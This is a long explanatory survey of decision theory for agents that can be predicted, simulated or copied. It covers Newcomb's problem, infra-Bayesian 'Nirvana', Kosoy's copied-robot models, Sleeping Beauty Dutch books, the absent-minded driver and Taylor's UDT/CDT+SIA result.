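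They say the Cartesian theory goes wrong because its prescription is undefined. A Cartesian agent must be given the probabilities of the percepts that would follow each action. Newcomb's problem does not settle whether these should be the causal or the evidential probabilities. The two-boxing AIXI described above in effect has the causal ones, which it learned from its experience of ordinary boxes.

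### An agent that may be the simulation

If the predictor runs the agent's program, there are two instances with the same history, and neither can tell which it is. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that this changes what causal decision theory recommends. He thinks predicting a human player almost perfectly would require a simulation so detailed that, on a functionalist view of the mind, the simulated player would be conscious and unable to tell its experience from the real player's.

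Suppose the agent has credence $q$ that it is the simulation and wants the real player to get as much money as possible. If it is the real player, the contents of the box are settled, and one-boxing costs $1,000. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so one-boxing gains the real player $1,000,000. One-boxing is better if

$$q\cdot 1{,}000{,}000 - (1-q)\cdot 1{,}000 > 0,$$

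which simplifies to $1{,}001{,}000\,q > 1{,}000$, or $q > 1/1001$.

Neal sets $q$ at one half, which makes one-boxing better by $499,500. The exact credence hardly matters because the threshold is low. Neal leaves digital agents aside, although he notes that a predictor could copy them perfectly. He is unsure whether two identical runs of such an agent would be two conscious beings or one. But an agent unsure how to count its instances would still one-box unless it was more than 99.9% confident of being the real player.

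The assumption that a simulated player would care about the real player's money matters much more. Neal considers a player who would not care. The predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the choice, whatever it is, so this player should decide as if it were real, and causal decision theory again recommends taking both boxes for any $q$ below 1. Neal finds this indifference "bizarre", since the simulated player thinks almost exactly as the real player does and is never sure that it isn't the real player. He even doubts that the indifference is coherent. It would require a concern for "me" that is separate from concern for people who resemble me, and he thinks such a concern would not extend to one's own future self, because a person changes from minute to minute.

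This argument is not conclusive. Someone might care about their future self because it will remember and continue their present life, but the real player doesn't remember or continue the simulation's life. For agents like AIXI, it is a substantial extra assumption that the simulation cares about the real player. AIXI values only the rewards in its own stream of percepts, and the simulation's stream never includes the million. Orseau's copy-centred agent would not care either, because it counts the rewards of its own successors, and the real player isn't a successor of the simulation. Neal had made the same argument in 2006, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He suggested that, instead of relying on sympathy, both instances might intend to give the money to the same charity. This works only for agents whose goals concern the world and not their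 own experiences.

Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes by the majority. The agent is now real with probability 1/4. If it is one of the simulations, its choice matters only when the other two disagree. Suppose every instance one-boxes with probability $p$. The expected gain from one-boxing is then

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 2p(1-p)\cdot 1{,}000{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 1{,}000.$$

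At $p = 1$ this comes to −$250, so an agent that is certain its other instances will one-box prefers to take both boxes. Neal's solution is to randomise, one-boxing with probability $p \approx 0.99983$, where the gain is zero. The real player then expects eight cents more than the $1,000,000 it would get from always one-boxing. However, the formula also gives −$250 at $p = 0$. If the agent expects the others to two-box, causal reasoning tells it to two-box as well, and the real player leaves with $1,000. Two-boxing can therefore still look right to an agent whose credence of being simulated is 3/4, so the 1/1001 rule depends on a single simulation determining the prediction.

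The repair also fails if the predictor doesn't use a simulation. Neal recommends two-boxing when the predictor relies on statistics about similar people. The agent's doubt about whether it is real, which helps it here, could also help a hostile simulator.

### Nirvana

Infra-Bayesianism changes what counts as a hypothesis, rather than having the agent work out which instance it is. An ordinary hypothesis is a probability distribution over what will happen, while an infra-Bayesian one is a set of distributions, with no probabilities over its members. In an example Kosoy gives on AXRP, a hypothesis about an endless string of bits might fix half of them, say every even-numbered bit at 0, and leave the others open. Economists call this ignorance Knightian uncertainty. The agent judges each policy by the distribution in the set that is worst for it, as if an opponent had picked that distribution,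 and chooses the policy with the best worst case. Kosoy and Appel nickname this opponent Murphy.

This alone does not make Newcomb's problem easier. If Murphy can freely choose whether the opaque box is full, he leaves it empty. One-boxing then yields nothing and two-boxing yields $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* adds a way to make Murphy's predictions accurate. It replaces the policy-dependent environment with a family of ordinary ones, each with a different policy written into it as the prediction. If the agent ever acts against the written policy, it goes to "Nirvana", an imaginary state with infinite reward. Murphy picks the environment that is worst for the agent, so he avoids any whose prediction the agent would contradict.

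| | Murphy predicts one box | Murphy predicts both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In each row, Murphy's best move is to predict correctly, so one-boxing has the better worst case and the agent one-boxes. Nirvana's reward need not be infinite. Kosoy and Appel also consider a version in which Nirvana gives the maximum ordinary reward at every later step, and in this table any value above $1,000 would be enough to make the agent one-box. The agent doesn't pursue Nirvana, because Kosoy and Appel require that for every policy Murphy has some environment in which Nirvana never occurs.

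The same device handles counterfactual mugging, a case in which, according to Kosoy, both causal and evidential decision theory fail. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, even though an agent that has already seen heads seems to have nothing to gain by paying. If Murphy predicts that a paying agent will refuse, the coin still lands heads half the time, and the agent then contradicts him by paying. Murphy therefore has to predict payers correctly, which makes paying the better policy.

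All of this keeps the Cartesian boundary. Each environment in the family still takes actions and returns observations, and the theorist connects the prediction to the agent by writing policies into the environments. The simulation is never represented as an instance of the agent, so the questions of whether it has experiences or cares about the real player don't arise. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, by contrast, requires locating the simulation in the physics first. The agent must also start with the correct description of each decision problem. Kosoy and Appel admit that this makes their survey of such problems "cheating, in a sense", because it leaves open whether the agent could learn that description.

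### Predictions that cannot be refuted

Nirvana deters false predictions only if the agent has a chance to prove them false. The post's example of a failure is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. The first box contains $1, and the predictor puts $100 in the second if it predicts that the agent would take only the second box on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only the second box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, which should earn $100.

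But Murphy can write in the policy "always take both boxes". The box is then empty, so the agent follows its policy, takes both, and gets $1. This matches Murphy's prediction, so the agent never reaches Nirvana. The prediction is wrong only about what the agent would do with a full box, which it never sees. The worst case is therefore $1, the same as for an agent that always takes both, so the theory does not rank the better policy higher.

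Kosoy and Appel call the problems their device can handle *pseudocausal*. Suppose a hypothesis allows some distribution over histories when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and another policy $\pi'$ would act the same way in every history with positive probability under that distribution. The hypothesis is pseudocausal if it always allows that distribution under $\pi'$ too. The transparent-box problem violates this condition. An agent that always takes both boxes is certain to see an empty box and take both. An agent following the better policy would also take both if it saw an empty box, but a perfect predictor would never show it one.

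A small chance of error restores the condition. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, an agent with the better policy will sometimes take the full box alone and refute Murphy, and any positive chance of an infinite reward deters him. With a 1% error rate, a correct prediction gives this agent $99.01 on average, while the false one gives it 99 cents plus 1% of the value of Nirvana. A finite Nirvana therefore deters Murphy only if it is worth more than about $9,800, and that threshold rises as the predictor improves.

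Perfect prediction is therefore harmless in ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the agent always gets to act on the prediction, and in counterfactual mugging, where the coin gives it a chance to. It causes trouble when an agent must give something up in a good situation for that situation to be possible, because a false prediction then keeps the agent out of it. Kosoy and Appel also get around this by treating some impossible events as having infinitesimal probability, so that even an unreachable Nirvana counts. The resulting hypotheses are no longer sets of ordinary environments.

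Even with this extension, changes to the policy in the very distant future must have little effect on the present. A predictor in a repeated Newcomb's problem is allowed to fill the box if the agent will one-box in the next 100 rounds. It is not allowed to fill the box only if the agent will one-box forever, because two-boxing even once, however late, would then change what is in the box today.

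## Can an agent that is repeatedly copied learn what it will observe?

In Newcomb's problem, the environment depends on the agent's policy because a predictor has run the agent's program. Vanessa Kosoy argued in an informal online note that copying can create the same dependence without a predictor. She was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky's "anthropic trilemma", a puzzle about what to expect when somebody can copy your mind.

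Copying biases what agents remember. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 10% chance of seeing a red light, and the environment turns every robot that sees it into ten copies. About 100 robots see red and become 1,000, while the other 900 are not copied. About 53% of the resulting 1,900 robots therefore remember a red light. If this happens every day, a typical robot will eventually remember red on about 53% of its days, although the physical chance is 10%. An agent that learns from its own memories, as AIXI does, would come to expect red about half the time.

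According to AXRP, infra-Bayesianism is meant for worlds that may not exactly match any hypothesis the agent can consider, such as a world with a predictor in AIXI's case. Kosoy argues that a Bayesian agent that is copied can fail even when the physical world is simple enough to be among its hypotheses.

### A population of robots

Kosoy starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and the agent's action. With a finite set $S$ of states and a finite set $A$ of actions, an ordinary process has a transition rule $T : A \times S \to \Delta(S)$, where $\Delta(S)$ is the set of probability distributions over states. In an "anthropic" Markov decision process, the rule is

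$$T : A \times S \to \Delta(\mathbb{N}^S).$$

An element of $\mathbb{N}^S$ lists how many robots there will be in each state. When a robot in state $s$ takes action $a$, the rule gives the probability that it becomes, for example, two robots in one state and one in another. If the list contains only zeros, the robot has no successor.

Every robot runs the same program and remembers its own states and actions, and the rule gives robots no way to affect each other. This is close to Orseau's restricted setting, but it has no numbered slots.

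Kosoy defines what "the robot" observes by drawing one of the robots that exist at step $n$, with equal chances, and reading its memory. This gives a probability distribution over histories for each $n$. The agent is selfish, meaning that its rewards depend only on the histories its own instances experience. Kosoy measures its success by the expected discounted reward in the history of a robot drawn late in the process.

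### Two states

Her first example has only one action, so the agent has nothing to decide. The process begins with one robot in state $s_0$. A robot in $s_0$ becomes a robot in $s_1$, and a robot in $s_1$ becomes two robots, one in $s_0$ and one in $s_1$.

At step 1, that robot remembers $s_0s_1$. At step 2 there are two robots, with the histories $s_0s_1s_0$ and $s_0s_1s_1$. At step 3 there are three, with the histories $s_0s_1s_0s_1$, $s_0s_1s_1s_0$ and $s_0s_1s_1s_1$. The number of robots follows the Fibonacci sequence from then on.

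| Step | Robots | Share whose history begins $s_0s_1s_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 8 | 5/8 |

A Cartesian hypothesis gives the opening $s_0s_1s_1$ a single probability, which stays the same when the robot lives another step. But the proportion of robots whose observations begin this way is 1/2 at step 2 and 2/3 at step 3, so no Cartesian hypothesis can match both.

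Kosoy first took this to mean that a robot might never finish learning, because the apparent chances keep shifting. She then corrected herself. The shares in the table settle down to about 0.618, and when there is no choice of action and the number of states is finite, one ordinary transition rule does fit in the long run, provided that every state can eventually lead to every other. Writing $E(t \mid s)$ for the expected number of robots in state $t$ that one robot in state $s$ produces, the rule is

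$$P(t \mid s) = \frac{E(t \mid s)\,\eta_t}{\sum_{t'} E(t' \mid s)\,\eta_{t'}}.$$

The numbers $\eta_s$ are positive and solve $\sum_t E(t \mid s)\,\eta_t = \lambda\,\eta_s$ for the largest possible $\lambda$, so they form an eigenvector of the table of expected numbers. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, they exist and are unique up to a common factor.

In the equation, a robot's importance $\eta_s$ is proportional to the total importance of the robots it produces, so $\eta_s$ measures how many descendants a robot in state $s$ will have in the distant future compared with robots in other states. If two transitions are equally common but one leads to a state with twice as many eventual descendants, twice as many robots in the distant future will remember that transition as the other.

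In the example, $\lambda\eta_{s_0} = \eta_{s_1}$ and $\lambda\eta_{s_1} = \eta_{s_0} + \eta_{s_1}$. These give $\lambda^2 = \lambda + 1$, so $\lambda$ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. A robot in $s_1$ therefore has about 1.618 times as many eventual descendants as one in $s_0$, and the reweighted chance of going from $s_1$ to $s_1$ is $1.618/2.618$, or about 0.618.

This rule is accurate for old memories but not for recent ones. Among robots that were in $s_1$ one step ago, exactly half are in $s_1$ now. For the transition before that, the share is 2/3, then 3/5, then 5/8 as we go further back, so the table also describes a robot's memory read backwards from the present. A robot that expects $s_1$ with probability 0.618 therefore predicts poorly what its immediate successors will see, but predicts well what its distant descendants will remember. As the history grows, the few recent transitions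 that don't fit the rule matter less.

### Three actions

The reweighting fails once the agent has a choice, because the number of descendants then depends on what the robots do. Kosoy's second example again has the states $s_0$ and $s_1$, but three actions. Action $a$ turns a robot in $s_0$ into two robots in $s_0$ and leaves a robot in $s_1$ unchanged. Action $b$ does the same with the states swapped. Action $c$ puts the robot in $s_0$ or $s_1$ with equal probability and makes no copies.

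If 600 robots all choose $c$, about 300 land in each state. If they all choose $a$ next, there are about 600 robots in $s_0$ and 300 in $s_1$, so two thirds of them remember that the toss gave $s_0$. If they all choose $b$ instead, the numbers are reversed and only one third remember $s_0$. Kosoy compares the policies $cacaca\ldots$ and $cbcbcb\ldots$, under which these shares hold indefinitely. The apparent chance that $c$ gives $s_0$ is 2/3 under the first policy and 1/3 under the second.

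Copying turns a fair coin into a policy-dependent environment, because the apparent chance of a percept now depends on the agent's next action. Leike and Hutter's definition of an environment does not allow this dependence.

For either policy alone, an ordinary environment would fit the record. A more elaborate one might predict from past actions whether $a$ or $b$ comes next. But suppose each robot chooses between $a$ and $b$ at random. Of the resulting 900 robots, 450 remember choosing $a$ and 450 remember choosing $b$. Two thirds of the first group had seen $s_0$, but only one third of the second had. In the robots' memories, the toss is therefore strongly correlated with a random choice made after it. No Cartesian environment can account for this, because it allows observations to be correlated with later actions only through the agent's policy, and this policy ignored the toss.

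The correlation matters for decisions. Suppose a toss that gives $s_0$ is worth 1 and choosing $b$ adds 0.1. The agent chooses between $a$ and $b$ after seeing the toss, so an agent with a Cartesian hypothesis regards the result as settled and chooses $b$. Late robots will then remember an average of $1/3 + 0.1 \approx 0.43$ per round, whereas they would remember 0.67 if the agent had always chosen $a$. Choosing $b$ resembles taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

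However, it is less clear here than in Newcomb's problem that anyone has lost. Choosing $b$ gives each robot 0.1 more and does not change its toss. It lowers the average only because it makes extra copies of the robots with bad memories. Whether this is worse depends on how the copies are counted. If a robot's copies shared its weight equally, as they do for Orseau's copy-centred agent, the two copies of a doubled robot would together count as much as one undoubled robot. The apparent chance of $s_0$ would then be 1/2 under both policies, and choosing $b$ would be better, with an average of 0.6 rather than 0.5. The two-state example would also become consistent, because the opening $s_0s_1s_1$ would have an apparent chance of 1/2 at every step from 2 onwards. So copying makes apparent chances depend on the policy if every robot counts equally, but need not do so if copies divide their parent's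 weight.

### A hypothesis for the average robot

Kosoy's remedy again has Murphy guess the agent's policy, with Nirvana to deter wrong guesses. Her hypothesis for copied robots works like this:

1. Murphy chooses a step $n$ and guesses the policy that the robots follow until then.
2. The transition rule and the guessed policy determine a simulated population at step $n$.
3. Chance picks one robot from that population.
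4. The agent receives the observations in that robot's history, one after another.
5. If the agent ever departs from the guessed policy, it goes to Nirvana. It also goes there after step $n$.

Nirvana gives the maximum ordinary reward of 1 at each step. The reward cannot be infinite here, because the agent always reaches Nirvana after step $n$, so every policy would have infinite value.

The set of distributions removes the contradiction in the two-state example. The opening $s_0s_1s_1$ has probability 1/2 if Murphy chooses $n = 2$ and 2/3 if he chooses $n = 3$. An ordinary hypothesis would have to assign the opening a single probability, whereas this one contains both and assigns no probabilities to the values of $n$. In the three-action example, an agent that always follows a toss with $a$ will quickly refute the guess that it chooses $b$. If Murphy guesses correctly, nearly all the agent's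 tosses give $s_0$ with an apparent chance of 2/3, so the hypothesis can represent the link that was missing from the Cartesian environments.

Murphy gains little from stopping early, because the agent then spends the rest of its life in Nirvana. What happens after step $n$ hardly affects the value if $n$ is much larger than $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps the agent cares about. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, only about 0.004% of the total weight remains after 1,000 steps.

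Much of this is unproved. Anyone can check the two numerical examples by counting robots, and the reweighted rule rests on a standard theorem, although Kosoy only states it. She only sketches the infra-Bayesian hypothesis. She argues that it agrees with what the average robot sees at each step, so the average robot will learn it, "assuming learnability". In AXRP episode 14 (2022), on infra-Bayesian physicalism, she says that regret bounds, which limit how much a learner loses compared with the best policy, carry over from ordinary reinforcement learning to sets of distributions. That makes the assumption reasonable but does not prove it for copied robots. She also says only that Bayesian agents "most probably" cannot learn such policy-dependent environments.

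If the robots learn the hypothesis, late robots should on average do nearly as well as the highest worst-case reward that any policy can have under it. Kosoy thinks that this reward equals the highest average any policy could achieve, but says that the claim still needs checking. The two appear to differ if the environment can delete robots. Suppose that in each round a robot splits into one that wins a reward of 1 and one that wins nothing. The winner can then continue or have itself deleted, while the loser always continues. If winners continue, late robots remember winning half their rounds on average. But Murphy can guess that winners delete themselves. The simulated population then contains a single robot, which has lost every round, and the agent receives that robot's observations. Because the agent never wins, it never makes the choice that could prove the guess wrong. Its worst-case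 reward is therefore almost 0 whether or not its policy is to continue.

The same failure occurs in the transparent-box problem, with an empty box instead of deletion. If every robot leaves at least one successor, the agent always has some chance to refute a false guess. But the guess may make that chance very small, and a finite Nirvana may then be too weak a deterrent.

### Counting rules as frames of reference

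Step 3 of the hypothesis requires a way to pick a robot, and giving each robot an equal chance is only one option. Kosoy expects the same conclusions for any fixed way of weighting the robots. She infers that a theory of belief doesn't need a rule for counting minds. Different counting rules are like frames of reference in physics, and an agent can be rational under all of them at once.

One policy can do well under both of the rules compared above, even though they recommend different actions after the toss, because the rules are mostly about different robots. After 100 rounds of $c$ followed by $a$, a robot drawn with equal chances remembers about 67 tosses that gave $s_0$. If copies divide their parent's weight, a robot drawn by weight remembers about 50. Both robots exist and run the same program, but a policy can give different actions for different histories. A robot with 67 such memories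 has evidence for the hypothesis based on equal counting, and one with 50 has evidence for the other, so each can act on what it has learned.

Kosoy's proposal, if it works, lets robots form beliefs without a choice of counting rule, but only when they have a record to learn from. Before the first copying, there is one robot with one history, and it can take only one action. If equal counting favours one action and divided weights another, its choice depends on its prior. The same is true of an agent that always avoids being copied, because its record looks the same under both rules. Anyone evaluating the agent's overall performance also still has to choose which average to use.

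### Moving memories into the state

In the discussion of Kosoy's note, one commenter doubted that the two-state example contained a contradiction and proposed making a robot's memory part of its state. A robot in the memory state $[s_0, s_1]$ then produces one robot in $[s_0, s_1, s_0]$ and one in $[s_0, s_1, s_1]$, and an ordinary Bayesian calculation gives the distribution of robots over memory states at every step. The share of robots in states that begin $[s_0, s_1, s_1]$ is 1/2 at step 2 and 2/3 at step 3, but these shares describe different populations, so they do not conflict.

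Kosoy replied that her robots already remember their histories, so her model contains this construction implicitly. She used "Bayesian hypothesis" to mean an ordinary Cartesian environment. The commenter also pointed out that a robot knows its own history and so always knows which memory state it is in. The robot instead needs probabilities for its next transition. For instance, an agent that copies itself whenever it wins a lottery would see gambling lead to winning more often than it physically does. Kosoy explained that the agent's rewards are selfish and that she averages them over a late population. The commenter, who had been thinking of a different type of reward, withdrew the objection.

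The commenter's calculation is correct, but it describes the whole population from outside. To predict its own observations, a robot would also need a self-locating belief about which member of the population it is or will become. An agent could reason this way, but its hypotheses would no longer be Cartesian environments, and it would nearly be describing the world first and then looking for itself in it.

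Kosoy's remedy keeps the Cartesian form, because it uses the simulated population only to generate a single history, which the agent experiences as one stream of observations. The transition rule also specifies in advance how many robots each robot becomes, so there is no need to identify the copies. She briefly outlines a fuller model in which a map assigns to each physical state a list of the viewpoints of the agents in it. This map acts as a bridge rule and is part of the hypothesis. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, instead uses a "bridge transform" to work out which computations the physical universe runs. The theory would then derive the number of copies, which the robot model takes as an input.

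## Can an agent lose money because it does not know which copy it is?

An agent that wakes up after its first copying has no record like the one Kosoy's robots learn from, so it must get its beliefs about its own location from somewhere else. Some ways of forming these beliefs, combined with some ways of making decisions, lead to a guaranteed loss of money.

### Eighteen green rooms and two red ones

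In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Outlawing Anthropics* (2009), an agent goes to sleep and wakes up as 20 copies. A binary digit of pi that the agent has never looked up serves as a coin. On heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. The experimenter then offers the copies in green rooms a deal in which every green-room copy gains $1 and every red-room copy loses $3. The deal goes ahead only if all the green-room copies agree. The copies care about each other, so each wants their total payoff to be as high as possible.

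On heads the deal brings in $18 − $6 = $12, and on tails it brings in $2 − $54 = −$52. Before going to sleep, the agent gives each outcome a probability of one half, so the deal is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 12 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 52 = -20$$

dollars, and it wants its copies to refuse. Now one of them wakes up and sees green walls. On heads 18 of the 20 copies would see this and on tails only 2, so the copy becomes 90% confident of heads. The deal now seems to be worth

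$$0.9\cdot 12 - 0.1\cdot 52 = +5.60$$

dollars, and the copy accepts. So does every other copy in a green room, since they all reason the same way.

A bookmaker can turn this reversal into a sure profit without knowing the digit. The evening before, he offers a bet on the same coin in which the agent loses $30 on heads and wins $34 on tails. The bet's expected value is +$2, so the agent takes it. In the morning the green-room copies accept the deal. On heads the total is −$30 + $12, and on tails it is $34 − $52, so the agent and its copies lose $18 whatever the digit is.

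The same problem arises even if the copies don't care about each other. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent only wants there to be more paperclips, and the deal creates one on heads and destroys three on tails. The deal's expected value is −1 paperclip before the agent sleeps and +0.6 for a copy in a green room.

Copying is not essential either. A commenter called Psy-Kosh replaced the copies with 20 people who want the group to do well. They draw marbles from a bucket that contains either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse, and everyone who draws green votes on the deal. All 20 people know who they are, and a person holding a green marble should clearly be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green. The reversal still occurs. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good point, and it suggests that the 90% estimate is not the mistake.

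Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should take responsibility for only its share of the joint decision, which is 1/18 on heads and 1/2 on tails. The deal is then worth $0.9\cdot 12/18 - 0.1\cdot 52/2 = -2$ dollars to a copy in a green room, so it refuses. On average 10 copies wake in green rooms, so the expected total is −$20, the same as the evening before. The original calculation was wrong because it counted the number of green-room copies twice. It made heads more probable because heads puts more copies in green rooms, and then it also credited each copy with the result of everybody's votes.

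### Two rules for self-locating belief

Yudkowsky's coin changes the colours of the rooms but not the number of copies. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the coin determines the number of awakenings. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the awakenings feel the same. How confident should she be, on waking, that the coin landed heads?

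Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) describes the two main rules for such beliefs. Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer should give each possible world the probability that an outsider would give it, then reason as if chosen at random from the members of its "reference class" (relevantly similar observers) in that world. Under the self-indication assumption, an observer should reason as if chosen at random from all observers it might be, across all possible worlds.

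Under self-sampling, Beauty's confidence in heads is 1/2, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake up at least once. Under self-indication it is 1/3, because she might be in any of three equally weighted awakenings, and only one follows heads. Philosophers call people who give these answers halfers and thirders. The two rules resemble the two ways of counting Kosoy's robots. A thirder gives every instance the full weight of its world, while a halfer divides that weight among the instances.

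In Yudkowsky's case, both rules give 90% if the reference class contains all 20 copies. If it contains only the copies that see green walls, self-sampling stays at 50%, because some copies see green walls whichever way the coin lands. An agent that reasons this way refuses the deal even if it treats itself as responsible for everyone's votes.

### Which Beauties lose their bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes one that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each awakening, she can take a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer considers both bets fair and would want them if the terms were slightly better. If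 she takes them all, she loses 5 either way, because on heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and on tails she wins 15 but loses 10 twice.

This works only if the halfer is a causal decision theorist, who judges the bet in front of her without considering what she does on the other day. An evidential decision theorist treats her acceptance as evidence that she also accepts on the other day, so she weighs a gain of 10 on heads against a loss of 20 on tails and refuses the bet.

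Under the evidential theory, thirders can face a sure loss instead. Rachael Briggs published a Dutch book against this pairing in 2010, as Conitzer notes in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015). A simple version offers a bet on Sunday that wins 25 on heads and loses 25 on tails, and a bet at each awakening that wins 10 on tails and loses 30 on heads. An evidential thirder is 2/3 confident of tails and expects to win the awakening bet twice if the coin landed tails, so it seems to be worth $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 20 - \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 30 \approx 3.33$. She takes both bets and loses 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

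Here is what each kind of Beauty thinks the two awakening bets are worth when she wakes up.

| | Hitchcock's bet on heads | The bet on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | 0 | −10 |
| Evidential halfer | −5 | −5 |
| Causal thirder | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| Evidential thirder | −10 | +3.33 |

On Sunday, a policy of accepting either of these bets at every awakening is worth −5. The two middle rows always agree with Sunday's judgement about whether to accept, and Briggs proved that this is no accident. Suppose that world $W$ has probability $P(W)$, that Beauty wakes up $N_W$ times in it, and that a bet brings her $X_W$ each time. On Sunday the policy of accepting is worth

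$$\sum_W P(W)\,N_W\,X_W.$$

The evidential halfer counts the number of awakenings, $N_W$, once, because she multiplies the payoff by it. The causal thirder also counts it once, because her credence in a world is proportional to it. The causal halfer does not count it, and the evidential thirder counts it twice, as Yudkowsky's green-room copies do.

Some halfers respond by giving up causal decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of the halfer position, argues that the causal theory is unsuitable for this problem. But Conitzer found a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders.

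In his version, Beauty wakes up on both days. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday she can take a bet that wins 22 if Tuesday's room is grey and loses 20 if it is the opposite colour. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can take a bet that loses 24 if Tuesday's room is grey and wins 9 if it is the opposite colour. If she takes every bet, she ends up with 22 − 24 = −2 if Tuesday's room is grey and −20 + 9 + 9 = −2 if it is the opposite colour.

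Suppose she wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders agree that "opposite" now has probability 2/3. A causal decision theorist values the second bet at $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 9 - \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 24 = -2$, so she declines. An evidential decision theorist notices that the room's color makes no difference to the bet. If she accepts here, she presumably also accepts in a black room, and would win 18 in total if "opposite" is true. The bet seems to be worth $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 18 - \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 24 = +4$, so she takes it.

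Conitzer diagnoses her mistake as a kind of selection bias. She counts what she would win in a black room on "opposite", but not what she would have lost if Monday's room had been black and Tuesday's grey, because the white walls rule out that case.

She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable, especially if a brain scan has shown her that the colour of the room doesn't influence her decisions. The problem also arises without amnesia, for copies that wake in different rooms at the same time. If two psychological twins share a bank account, and one wakes in the white rooms and the other in the black ones, they accept the same bets and lose money.

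A loss to a bookmaker who knows more than the bettor would prove little about the bettor's reasoning. In an example Hitchcock gives, the bookmaker beats a thirder by offering the second bet only on Monday, which requires knowing what day it is. The Dutch books against the causal halfer and the evidential Beauties don't require this knowledge, since the bookmaker could sleep, wake and forget along with Beauty and still profit. A causal thirder would decline those bets, so the losses come from how the other Beauties reason and not from their situation.

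### Where causal thirders go wrong

Conitzer proves that a causal thirder maximises her expected total in every "additive" game. A game is additive if each choice adds an amount to the total that doesn't depend on the other choices, and no choice affects how often she wakes or what she knows when she does. The bets on Sleeping Beauty above are all additive, but Yudkowsky's deal is not, because a single refusal cancels it for everyone.

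When an agent's payment depends on the combination of its choices, good beliefs about which copy it is may not prevent a loss. In a game that Conitzer calls Three Awakenings, Beauty wakes on three days without remembering the others and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that she does the same thing on the other two days. Pressing Right today then raises her payment from $200 to $300 if she presses Left on both of those days, and from nothing to $100 if she presses Right on both. If she reasons causally, she therefore presses Right every day and gets $100, though she would have gotten $200 by pressing Left every day.

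This game has no coin, and everybody agrees that each day has probability 1/3, so no rule for self-locating belief could be at fault. Conitzer concludes that we should be careful about judging beliefs by how much money they make. In another variant, a Beauty with absurd beliefs about a biased coin earns more than one whose beliefs are correct.

### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a smaller puzzle of the same sort in 1997. A driver will come to two identical exits from a motorway and will not remember at the second whether he has already passed the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver can't plan to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, because he can't tell them apart. The best he can do is continue with some probability $p$ whenever he sees an exit.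 This plan is worth

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3.

The driver has no reason to depart from his plan when he reaches an exit, if he counts each visit equally, as a thirder does. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on 2/3 of trips, on average, so his credence in being at the first is $1/(1 + \tfrac{2}{3}) = 3/5$. Leaving is worth nothing at the first exit and 4 at the second, so its expected value is $\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 4 = 8/5$. Continuing from the first exit brings him to the second, where his plan yields $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 = 2$ on average, and continuing from the second yields 1. The expected value of continuing is therefore $\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 1 = 8/5$, the same as that of leaving.

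(It may seem suspicious that the plan is worth 8/5 at an exit but only 4/3 at home. The average over visits counts a trip twice if it reaches the second exit, and those are the more profitable trips.)

The other pairings are less stable. A causal halfer who divides the weight of each trip among its exits has credence 2/3 that he is at the first one. He thinks continuing is worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so he will always continue and get 1. A thirder who keeps his credence at 3/5 but assumes that any change of mind applies at both exits would rather continue with probability 1/3, which is also worth 1.

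### Taylor's theorem

The agreement between the driver's plan and his reasoning on the road is an instance of a general result in Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). UDT is updateless decision theory, which chooses, before any observation, the policy with the highest expected utility. CDT is causal decision theory, and SIA is the self-indication assumption. A commenter on Taylor's post points out that the result already appears in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper.

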